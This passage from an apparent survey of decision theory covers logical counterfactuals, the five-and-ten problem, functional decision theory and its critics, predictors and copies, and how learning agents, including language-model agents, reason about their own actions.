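| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
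| Always take the ten | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the five | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the five if 0, the ten if 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that knows the bit is 0 has no reason to give up five dollars, because the reward is no longer available. An agent that knows the bit is 1 can't affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. So the agent always takes the ten and earns the least. Poker players face something similar when they play a strong hand in a way that hides how strong their hands are at other times. With ordinary uncertainty, an agent could choose the policy that was best according to the probabilities it had before it saw the bit. Nobody knows how to do the same for mathematical facts, because a logical inductor doesn't form its beliefs by updating a fixed set of starting probabilities.

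Probabilities have been more useful in the related problem of how an agent can trust its later self or a successor. For agents that act only on proofs, Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle to such trust. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. But trusting a successor is a different task from working out what would follow from an act the agent doesn't take.

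### Is the question confused?

Taylor thinks the search for logical counterfactuals is a mistake, because nobody has given a good account of them and reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* proposes two ways to do without them.

On the first, *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened had the agent acted differently. While it is choosing, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can use material conditionals about each act. Once it knows its act, the conditionals about the other acts become trivially true and useless. But an observer who has already worked out what the agent will do can't use these conditionals to judge whether it chose well. Spurious proofs can also return if the agent becomes sure of its act too early.

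Taylor later expressed this view in *linear logic*, where each premise can be used only once, like a dollar put in a vending machine. The robot begins with one token called Start, which it can exchange for five dollars or for ten. It can plan either exchange but carry out only one. The robot can infer that its program outputs ten only after taking the ten, when it gets another token that allows the inference. This lets it compare both options without imagining that its program has an impossible output. But the designer still has to specify what each exchange gives, as with McCarthy's axioms about results, and which other programs' outputs the robot may infer from its own.

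On the second alternative, if the robot had acted differently, it would have had different source code. If a robot sees that its code is A and takes the ten, it should evaluate taking the five by supposing that its code was B and that it would have seen B, rather than by asking what code A would do if it took the five. This supposition is coherent, but it requires a different past, in which the programmers wrote B.

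Demski objects that worlds with such programmers might differ from ours in other ways. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a robot that would go right despite that experience. Perhaps such robots exist mainly in worlds where going right yields 100, in which case our robot would go right too. Taylor replies that it would be even stranger for a program that always picks the best act to pick a worse one, and accepts that the proposal resembles evidential decision theory. Demski's objection seems right, because the robot would be treating a world with higher rewards as a result of its act. Taylor has since moved back towards nonrealism.

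A more cautious version changes the code as little as possible. The designer writes the world as a function of the robot's program, then evaluates that function for a copy of the program altered only to output five in this situation. The altered program does output five, so the "if" part is now true and the spurious proofs disappear. Some people conclude that the whole puzzle came from treating the "if" of logic as a counterfactual. Others doubt that counterfactuals have any definition beyond whatever is convenient for a given purpose. Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that a satisfactory general method exists, or even that their questions are meaningful.

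Demski and Garrabrant answer that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't remove the mystery, because intelligent agents do something when they decide, and nobody can yet write down what it is. Both sides are partly right. Replacing the program is enough for the plain five-and-ten problem and needs no impossible worlds. But the function has to specify where the altered program goes. If the second machine predicts the robot by running a copy of its code, the designer has to choose whether to alter that copy too.

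## Copies, predictors and where the agent is located

A designer who evaluates the five by changing the robot's program has to decide which other machines to change with it, because software can run in several places and other machines can simulate it. Suppose, as before, that another machine hands the robot an extra ten dollars whenever it gets the answer "five". It could get this answer from

- a copy of the robot that faces the same two bills in another room;
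- a predictor that ran the robot's program yesterday on the picture its camera will supply today;
- a probe that reads the robot's register just before the arm moves.

The program in fact outputs "ten", so the robot takes the ten and earns 10 dollars in all three cases. What the five would have been worth depends on what the designer supposes to be different:

| Source of the answer | Only this arm moves differently | This robot's register changes | The program outputs "five" wherever it runs |
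|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in another room | $5 | $5 | $15 |
| Yesterday's run | $5 | $5 | $15 |
| Probe on the register | $5 | $15 | $15 |

If the robot doesn't know the other machine's answer and gives probability p to "five", it still ranks the ten above the five when it varies only its own motion, because taking the ten is worth 10 + 10p dollars and taking the five is worth 5 + 10p. If it varies the output everywhere it occurs, including in the other machine, taking the five is better by five dollars.

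The probe is the easy case, because an ordinary intervention on the register gives 15 dollars, as before. But nothing in the robot's hardware today can affect yesterday's run or the chip in the other room. Their only connection to the robot's hardware today is that the same program runs in each case.

If yesterday's run was detailed enough, the robot also can't tell whether it is the machine in the room or the predictor's simulation of it. In Taylor's terms, it effectively runs on both computers. Let q be its probability of being the simulation. An output of "five" gains ten dollars if it is the simulation and loses five if it isn't, so even under the causal rule, "five" is the better output when 10q > 5(1 − q), or q > 1/3. This argument holds only if the simulated robot cares how much the real one earns and the predictor really runs simulations.

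### A shared property is not a shared base

Supervenience connects the robot's evaluation to its own voltages, but not to those of a copy in another room. If a stray particle made the copy hold "five" while the robot held "ten", supervenience would still be true of both machines. The analogy with mental causation therefore fails at a third point. Exclusion concerns one state and its physical base, while copies and predictors are separate systems, and supervenience does not connect the robot's evaluation to them.

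The earlier repairs don't help. Woodward's exemption lets an intervention on the evaluation change the evaluation's base. The copy's voltages are not part of that base, and an engineer could set them independently, so under Weslake's rule they can be included in the model as an ordinary variable. An intervention on the robot then does not change them. Applied literally, interventionism gives the five-dollar answer for the copy and for yesterday's run.

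Non-reductive physicalists hold that the robot and its copy share the property of having evaluated ten as better. But things that share a property needn't change together. If two paint chips are scarlet and someone repaints one, the other is still scarlet. To claim that the copy's output would vary with the robot's, one must give a reason that applies to programs but not to paint.

### Drescher's choice machines

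Gary Drescher looked for such a reason in *Good and Real* (2006). He describes "choice machines", deterministic systems that select an action because of the consequences they represent it as having. A device that looks up a stored response for each situation is not a choice machine.

Drescher says a means-end link holds between an act and a goal if the goal would be achieved were the machine to take the act. Most such links are causal, but Drescher argues that some are not. In Newcomb's problem, taking just one box is a means to that box containing the million, although the act doesn't put the million there. On this view, taking the five is a means to getting the bonus in all three of the robot's cases. Ahmed's Suzie also escapes her trap, because lowering her hand is a means to P being true, even though P is about the state of the world in 10 million BC.

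The hard part is to exclude false links, such as taking the ten as a means to a healthy battery.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a way to tell the two kinds of link apart. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both adding 6288 and 1048. They may differ in design, but if both work and one displays 7336, so will the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators are pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that different implementations of a function give identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

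Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent should choose the output of its decision function that would lead to the best outcome. An agent following the causal rule scores an act a by supposing do(my act = a). Under FDT, it instead supposes do(the output of my decision function = a), in a graph with a node for that output, like the one Soares and Fallenstein examine.

In the paper's first example, an agent chooses whether to cooperate with or defect against a psychological twin who reasons in exactly the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Let c be the probability that the twin cooperates.

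- Varying only the agent's own act, cooperating is worth 1,000,000c and defecting is worth 1,000,000c + 1,000.
- Varying the output in both rooms, cooperating is worth 1,000,000 and defecting is worth 1,000.

FDT also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, with the same scores as the evidential rule. It differs from that rule in the *smoking lesion* problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1 per cent risk. An evidential decision theorist may refrain from smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision and so stays the same whichever output the agent supposes.

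The robot's weak battery is like the lesion, so FDT holds the battery fixed and lets the predictor's answer vary. This reference's last two tests require that combination, and neither standard rule provides it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good argument that the two cases differ. Before the prediction, even a causal decision theorist would gladly be bound to take one box, because that would make the million more likely, but the same person would refuse to be bound not to smoke, because that would do nothing about the lesion.

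However, the agent needs the graph before it can use the rule. As the last section described, it is hard to suppose a different output for a fixed function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the dependencies in the graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

### Two graphs for the twin

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the choice of graph explicit. In a *mechanised* graph, each variable has a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. If a predictor has studied the agent, the prediction depends on this rule rather than on the act. Predicting the rule also avoids the contradiction that arose when Bob, the rebel, saw a prediction of his own act, because a predictor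 can correctly say what he would do on seeing a particular message.

The twin problem can be drawn as two causal graphs. In the physical graph, the shared source code is a cause of both decision rules, and changing how the code compiles on one machine doesn't affect the other. In the *logical-causal* graph, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the twin's, so changing the agent's rule also changes the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues combine this distinction with one between *updateful* theories, which choose an act based on what the agent has observed, and *updateless* theories, which choose a whole decision rule without taking the observation into account. In their scheme, FDT is updateless and uses the logical-causal graph.

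The difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million dollars in one box if it expects that the agent would take only that box on seeing the money inside.

| Theory | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
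| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless causal theorist takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without using any logical arrows, because the prediction is an ordinary effect of the decision rule. Only the twin case requires a logical arrow, and only for an agent that has to choose after its code already exists. The person who writes the shared source code doesn't need one, because changing the code before installing it in both rooms changes both machines by ordinary causation.

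The three kinds of theory also need different evidence. An evidential model requires only observations of similar agents. A causal model could come from an experiment that randomly assigned acts to such agents. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to discover the effects of a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest updateless evidential theory as a probable substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on problems whose definition philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion. But a designer whose robots have weak batteries may face a problem of this kind in practice.

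### Bombs, fathers and reversed rewards

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case where FDT seems to recommend a terrible act. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only because she expected you to take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT still recommends Left, because if your function had output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have output it too, and there would be no bomb.

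MacAskill thinks that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should take the act with the better result. FDT's defenders can answer that programs that take Left save 100 dollars in almost every run. Both points are correct, because the first is about an act and the second is about a program. A designer who chose the program before the prediction and cared only about average results could reasonably prefer Left. But a robot that can see the bomb knows it is in the one run where this program does badly.

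Schwarz, who reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory treats too many facts as depending on the agent's choice. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended against children, the man might not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. But he already exists, and his decision can't change that.

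Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility and doesn't contradict mathematics. This supposition would also change fewer other things. Yesterday's prediction would vary with the kind of agent the robot is, because the predictor examined this robot. But a machine that someone else built independently to run the same program wouldn't change, and neither would the man's father. This looks safer than FDT, although it gives up the gains from cooperating with a twin whose program has a separate origin.

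FDT's defenders argue that its followers end up richer. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz replies with a variant, Newcomb's Revenge, where the predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take *two* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the variant, so agents who would take two in the original get $1,001,000 and those who would take one get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares claim success for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, and admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz doesn't see why the original is any fairer. A designer can set fairness aside and ask which kind of predictor the robot is likely to meet.

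### Near-copies

Most predictors don't run the agent's program. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor knows only where people come from. On the most natural reading of FDT, the agent's choice and the prediction are then merely correlated, like smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem, so the agent should take both boxes. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes in most of the problems that were supposed to motivate it.

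One can also imagine a series of cases, from a lesion to a full simulation, in which each is slightly more like a predictor than the last. FDT's advice has to switch somewhere along the series. Suppose the machine that pays the robot's bonus gets the robot's output right 90 per cent of the time.

- If its answer counts as depending on the robot's function, the five is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 dollars and the ten is worth 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.
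- If its answer counts as merely correlated, the ten is worth five dollars more than the five.

A tiny difference in the machine can therefore turn a three-dollar advantage for the five into a five-dollar advantage for the ten. A defender of FDT could treat dependence as a matter of degree, so that the advantage shrinks gradually and the advice switches only where the options are equally good. That would answer the objection, because every theory that compares expected values switches its advice at such points. But it requires a measure of how much one process depends on the function another computes, and FDT doesn't provide one.

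### Calculators, stones and neural networks

FDT also assumes that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator computes a different function from ours, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, it computes the same one. MacAskill concludes that which function the calculator computes depends on how we interpret its display.

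This example is less damaging than it looks, because a simple change of labels doesn't remove the dependence. If the second machine wrote "ten" for "five" and "five" for "ten", the robot could still work out from its own output what the machine would write. The problem arises when the two outputs correspond only because of how the labels were chosen.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite program that takes no input. By his argument, a stone warming in the sun implements every such program.

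1. In one run, the robot's program is in the states Reading, Comparing, Ten and Moving, in that order.
2. The stone is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states at four successive moments s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄.
3. Let s₁ count as Reading, s₂ as Comparing, s₃ as Ten and s₄ as Moving.
4. The stone has now been through the program's states in the right order.

If s₃ counted as Five, the stone would be a machine that chose the five. FDT risks implying that irrelevant things would change with the agent's output. MacAskill worries, for example, that if some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, FDT would have to treat the economy as varying with the agent's choice.

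David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must also be one that would have gone into the right states if things had gone differently. If the camera had shown a one-dollar bill and a twenty, the robot's register would have held "twenty", but the stone would have warmed in the same way. This requirement uses counterfactuals to define implementation, when the designer wanted implementation to help define counterfactuals. This circularity isn't vicious, because these counterfactuals concern inputs, and an engineer can test them by putting different bills on the table.

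For neural networks, researchers use a stricter test of this kind, called *causal abstraction*. They record part of a network's internal state on one input, insert it while the network runs on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if they made the same swap in the algorithm the network is thought to implement. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so they first apply a reversible function, the *alignment map*, to separate the variables.

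Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any reversible function, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task. The proof's other main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. The result doesn't make a network that takes the ten match an algorithm that takes the five, because it applies only when their outputs already agree.

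One experimental task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Sutter and colleagues found maps that perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random, untrained weights, which can't do the task. When they restricted the maps to linear functions, the match came close to perfect only for a fully trained model. The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

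So to find out whether another network reaches its decisions in the same way the robot does, a designer has to restrict the maps or require them to work on new cases. Either requirement would exclude many spurious matches, much as Chalmers's requirement excludes the stone. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. If the other network's answer is supposed to vary with the robot's, the limit the designer chooses can change which bill the robot should take.

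### Kosoy's definition of a running program

Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) is an attempt to define which computations a world runs without anyone having to choose a map from physical states to computations. Each hypothesis describes the physical world and the outputs of programs together. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one. An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines from a hypothesis which programs are running. Roughly, a program runs in a world if the physical facts would have been different had its output been different.

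In a much simplified example, the robot doesn't yet know whether a program f outputs 5 or 10. It considers a screen and a stone.

| Output of f | Screen | Stone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shows "5" | Warms up |
| 10 | Shows "10" | Warms up |

What the screen shows varies with the output of f, so the machine behind it counts as running f. The stone warms up whatever the output is, so it doesn't count as running f, even if someone later calls its warmth "ten".

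An agent of this kind chooses by supposing that its program gives a certain output everywhere the program runs. It doesn't need a pointer to a particular body, because it is located wherever the physical facts depend on its program. The copy and yesterday's run therefore change with the robot's choice, but the battery doesn't. One drawback is that Kosoy's original theory can't represent an agent that would prefer some computation not to run, such as a detailed simulation of someone in pain.

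The answers also depend on which hypotheses the agent finds plausible. Once the robot knows that f outputs 10, "the screen shows whatever f outputs" and "the screen shows 10 regardless" fit that screen equally well. Kosoy's agent gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. If a predictor has correctly forecast thousands of different choices, the simplest explanation may well be that it runs the robot's program, since the alternative hypothesis has to list each answer separately. A preference for simplicity gives the agent much less reason to treat the prediction as depending on the choice when there is only one forecast, or when the predictor knows only which factory the robot came from.

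## How learning agents treat their own actions

A robot that nobody has given a causal graph can try to learn from experience what its acts lead to. AIXI, the ideal learner that considers every computable environment, does this about as generally as possible. An environment ν is a rule for the probability of the next observation e, given the history h and an action a. AIXI's prediction is the weighted average

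P(e | h, a) = the sum over ν of w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

where w(ν | h) is the current weight of ν. After each step, AIXI raises the weight of the environments that predicted the observation well.

AIXI's action never changes the weights it gives to possible environments. The action is an input from outside the environment, like a button press in Alexei's video game, and every environment specifies a response to every possible action. AIXI can therefore evaluate an action it is certain not to take, without dividing by zero. But it can't treat its own choice as evidence about a copy of itself or a predictor. It also assumes that nothing in the environment can alter how it chooses, so it can't represent an accident that damages its processor.

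### Predicting actions and observations together

The obvious fix is to let each hypothesis describe a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent then uses what it does, as well as what it sees, to update the weight it gives each hypothesis. Suppose the robot gets an extra ten dollars if a copy in another room takes the five. The robot considers two universes, equally likely at first. In one, the shared program favours the five, and in the other it favours the ten. In both, each machine independently takes the other bill by mistake one time in 100.

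| How the robot treats its act | Taking the five is worth | Taking the ten is worth |
|---|---|---|
| As an input from outside | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| As evidence, in the first round | $14.80 | $10.20 |
| As evidence, after both took the five once | $14.90 | $19.80 |

In the first round, the robot's taking the five is good evidence that the copy will take it too. After both have done so, the robot is almost certain that their program selects the five. It would now attribute taking the ten to a malfunction, which the copy wouldn't share. The robot therefore expects the copy to take the five again, so that it can get both the ten and the bonus by switching. The copy reasons in the same way, so both switch and each gets only ten dollars. An agent's own act is evidence in favour of cooperating with a copy only if the agent's hypotheses attribute a different act to a different program rather than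 to a malfunction.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct version of this repair. Their *joint AIXI* applies AIXI's preference for simplicity to the combined sequence of actions and observations. They prove that its model can fail in an extremely simple environment, where each observation repeats the last action, a 0 or a 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability the model assigns to the observations so far falls towards 0. In ordinary AIXI, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the repeating environment is one of its hypotheses. The joint model has to predict the actions too, and the proof uses an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to make its predictions fail.

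The model reserves some probability for the sequence breaking off, because some programs stop producing output. Dividing this probability among the possible continuations partly fixes the failure: the model then learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance. They also don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever form one of the misleading sequences. Because the agent's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, which leaves no useful guarantee about those choices.

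### Agents that appear in their own hypotheses

Convergence theorems for learners usually require a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent gives the true hypothesis positive weight. For an embedded agent, the true hypothesis includes the agent itself. A designer can't simply add it to the agent's list of hypotheses, because the agent's choices depend on that list, so each addition may change the behaviour that the new hypothesis was supposed to describe.

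Meulemans and colleagues solve this with an idealised predictor that the agents inside the hypotheses can also consult. They prove that its answers can be consistent, so that they stay correct when the agents they describe act on them. The predictor is not computable, and every agent has to consult the same one. Their agents must also give some probability to every possible history, so that no action leads to 0/0. Under these conditions they prove three main results:

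- The agent's predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions of its own acts.
- In repeated games where everyone sees every move, each agent ends up with nearly correct beliefs about how play will go, and its strategy is the best one according to those beliefs.
- If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play comes close to an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each strategy is best by a shared standard for what the others would do if the agent departed from it.

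The agents rank acts by conditional probability, as in evidential decision theory, so they can learn to cooperate with copies of themselves. In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy. Each assigns a starting probability α to that hypothesis and the remaining probability to the hypothesis that the other player's strategy is an independent draw from the same pool.

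The agent cooperates once it thinks a copy more likely than an independent player. Let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far, against an opponent who did the same. The condition for cooperating is then α > m / (1 + m). With invented values for m, it works out as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | α must be above |
|---|---|---|
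| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Without end | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Agents with α = 0.3 defect twice and then cooperate for good, because two rounds of identical moves have made the copy hypothesis more likely. Agents with α = 0.05 defect forever. Unlike the robot, these agents don't switch back, because the strategies in the pool are deterministic. There are no slips, so a different act always means a different strategy.

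Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity favours a high α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that such a preference always makes an agent's beliefs about itself and about its environment depend on each other. This result is a good reason not to assume independence, but it doesn't show that the dependence between any two real systems would be strong enough to make them cooperate.

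### What the agent believes about the act it has ruled out

Once an agent is sure that it will cooperate, the probability that the other player defects if it defects is 0/0 again. Meulemans and colleagues define this probability as a limit. They take a series of models in which every act has some small probability, and let that probability shrink to zero. But different series give different answers. Let ε be the shrinking probability:

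- If both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, then an agent that defects should expect the other to defect, and gets 1.
- If both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and the agent alone defects with probability ε, then an agent that defects should expect the other to cooperate, and gets 3.

Both series end with both players certain to cooperate, so nothing the players observe can show which series is right. In an embedded equilibrium, a separate probability distribution over the permitted universes determines this. Nature might set which universes are permitted, as with genetic relatives, or a designer might, by installing the same program in both machines. Someone must therefore supply this information before the definition can be used to work out what else would have changed had a player acted differently.

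Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents are also unsure what rewards their actions will bring, any deterministic behaviour can be an equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, and because it never departs from the routine, it never gets evidence against this belief.

They present the framework as a way to get the benefits of functional decision theory without logical counterfactuals. An agent that doesn't know which program it is running can suppose, without contradiction, that it is running a different one. They similarly propose, in discussing free will, that several acts are possible for an agent because it is uncertain about its own program. Both ideas depend on that uncertainty. The five-and-ten robot has read its program and deduced what it will do, so its beliefs about what would happen if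 it took the five come from whatever unlikely hypotheses it hasn't quite ruled out.

### Mistaking one's own act for someone else's

A language model learns to predict the next item in recorded sequences. It becomes an agent when software carries out the actions it predicts and adds them to the sequence it reads. The model can then make mistakes if it treats its own actions as evidence of something that only the people in the records knew.

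Suppose a model learns from records of a person choosing between two envelopes, one with five dollars and one with ten. The person nearly always peeks first and picks the ten 95 per cent of the time, but the records don't mention the peeking. The model then has to choose without peeking, and it picks the left envelope at random. It can keep that envelope or pay a dollar to look inside both and take the better one.

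- If it reads its choice as the person's, it gives the ten a 95 per cent chance of being on the left. Keeping the envelope seems worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75 dollars, and looking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it keeps the envelope.
- If it treats its choice as an intervention, the chance stays at 50 per cent. Keeping is worth 7.50 dollars, so it pays to look.

The first model loses $1.50 a round on average because it treats its own actions as evidence and so forms a false belief. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues called this problem self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). Their remedy is the second calculation, in which the model updates on what it observes but not on what it does. In *Limitations of agents simulated by predictive models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues found another remedy, which is to retrain the model on sequences that include its own actions and their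 results. The model then learns that its choices don't reflect hidden knowledge.

This seems to conflict with the advice to treat one's act as evidence about a copy. The two cases differ in whether the model is right about where the act came from. The envelope was picked at random, but the model wrongly attributes the choice to someone who had peeked. A robot is right to attribute its choice to a program it shares with a copy. Treating every act as an intervention prevents the mistake about the envelope but discards the evidence about the copy. Retraining can in principle keep that evidence, though the model then learns only about acts it has taken.

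### Replaying the same luck with a different act

Engineers who build counterfactual models usually avoid these questions by specifying the causal structure themselves. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) do this for a language model that configures a 5G mobile network. An operator types a request, the model turns it into network settings, the network responds, and the model writes a report. The operator may then want to know what would have happened if the request had been different.

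To work out what would have happened under a different request, the system replays the episode with the same random factors. A language model picks each word partly at random. We can describe the pick as adding a random number to the logarithm of each word's probability and choosing the word with the highest total. Suppose "five" has probability 0.3 and "ten" has 0.7, and their random numbers are 1.0 and 0.5. The totals are −0.20 and 0.14, so the model writes "ten". If a different request makes the words equally likely, the same random numbers give 0.31 and −0.19, and the model writes "five". The random factors affecting the network are hidden, so a second neural network estimates them from what happened, and a simulator runs the new settings under the estimated conditions.

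Farzaneh and colleagues tested this on an emulated network, where they could find the true answer by rerunning the emulator with the same random seed. Over 100 cases, the average error in predicted data rates was 0.15 for replay and 0.28 for a fresh run of the emulator with the new request. For delay, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. A language model judge picked the replayed report as closest to the truth in 92 cases. The fresh run did worse, even though it used the more realistic emulator, because its random events differed from those in the original run.

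The method changes the agent's input, whereas the robot's counterfactual keeps the input the same and changes the output. An engineer could adapt the method by overwriting the settings and keeping the estimated luck. This would cut the connection between the agent and the network, as McCarthy and Hayes do.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train agents by replaying past events with different actions but the same random noise. The next state of the world is modelled as a function of the present state, the action and this noise. An ordinary *world model*, which predicts what follows an action, samples new noise each time. The paper's counterfactual world model starts from what was observed and predicts what another action would have changed. The training method then compares the actual return with the returns of replays under other actions, which separates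 good choices from good luck.

The advantage of counterfactual models is clearest when most of the variation has nothing to do with the agent. In one test, many agents each try to match a number, and all receive the same reward, minus the sum of their squared errors. If one agent is off by 2 and another by 5, both get −(4 + 25) = −29. The first agent can work out that a perfect choice would have earned −25 by keeping the other's 25 and changing its own 4 to 0. An ordinary world model would have to predict the 25. As the number of agents grew, counterfactual models remained easier to learn than ordinary world models.

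Kim and colleagues also tested the method on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. They trained an image generator on recorded play, ran it backwards to recover the noise behind an observed frame, and then ran it forwards from that noise with a different action. In the replay, the dinosaur jumps but the cactus stays where it was. Over 15 training runs, agents trained with these replays hit 3.77 per cent of obstacles, compared with 7.89 per cent for agents trained with an ordinary world model. The rate for the ordinary world model varied widely between runs, so the more reliable finding may be that replays make bad runs rarer.

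### When the luck depends on the program

Replaying the luck assumes that it would have been the same whatever the agent's policy. The proofs in *Look Back* state this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable for cacti. It fails for a predictor. Suppose the second machine knows the robot's program and pays it ten dollars times the probability that it will take the five. If that probability is p, the robot earns on average

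5p + 10(1 − p) + 10p = 10 + 5p

so it does best by always taking the five, for 15 dollars. A replay keeps the second machine's payment as it was and changes only the act, which makes the five look five dollars worse every time. Training on such replays pushes p down to 0, and the robot earns 10. The test with many agents has a similar limitation. Each agent there had its own policy, so it was right to keep the others' errors fixed. If all of them ran one program, changing that program would change every error at once.

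The problem also arises outside replays. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies learners that estimate the value of each action from experience. It proves that such a learner can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal when the predictor predicts that policy. Always taking the five fails this condition, because when the second machine predicts that the robot will take the five, the robot would get five dollars more by taking the ten.

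Some of these learners never settle on one choice. Suppose the second machine adds ten dollars to whichever bill the robot is less likely to take. While the robot mostly takes the ten, the five is worth 15 dollars and the ten is worth 10, so the robot learns to prefer the five. Once it mostly takes the five, the five is worth 5 dollars and the ten is worth 20, so the robot learns to prefer the ten again.

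Language models can also reason about such problems in words. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues put Newcomb-like questions to many of them in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). Some questions had uncontroversial answers, while decision theorists disagree about others. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory on the disputed ones. This doesn't show that evidential decision theory is correct, since the models had learned from human writing about the dispute. A model's opinion about Newcomb's problem also may not predict what it does when it faces a predictor.

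Choices alone don't reveal which counterfactuals a system uses. Meulemans and colleagues describe a learner that treats its actions as inputs from outside, as AIXI does, but gives some weight to the hypothesis that the other player copies its move. This learner can end up cooperating with its twin, as the embedded agents in their paper do. It wrongly believes that its cooperation *causes* the twin's, but an observer who saw only the moves couldn't tell it from an embedded agent. The false belief could matter later, for instance if the learner met a player that wasn't a copy but had happened to make the same moves so far.

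### Can an agent just try each option?

For ordinary repeated choices, a robot needs no theory of counterfactuals, because it can try each option and see what happens. If it takes each bill 20 times at random, as Schwarz's robot tried out its motor commands, it will know what each one pays. Nobody has to specify what would happen if the robot chose the five, because sometimes it does choose the five.

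A predictor defeats this method because it responds to the robot's policy, not to single random trials. The method fails more directly when an option is dangerous. If an act destroys the robot one time in 100, the robot has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving the 100 trials it might need to notice the danger. Meulemans and colleagues discuss *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This can lead an agent to abandon the belief that any change of routine would be a disaster, and some ideal agents that explore in this way are certain to become optimal in the long run. But the same exploration can also leave an agent unable to affect anything. This is compatible with the optimality result only because every policy counts as optimal for an agent that can't affect anything.

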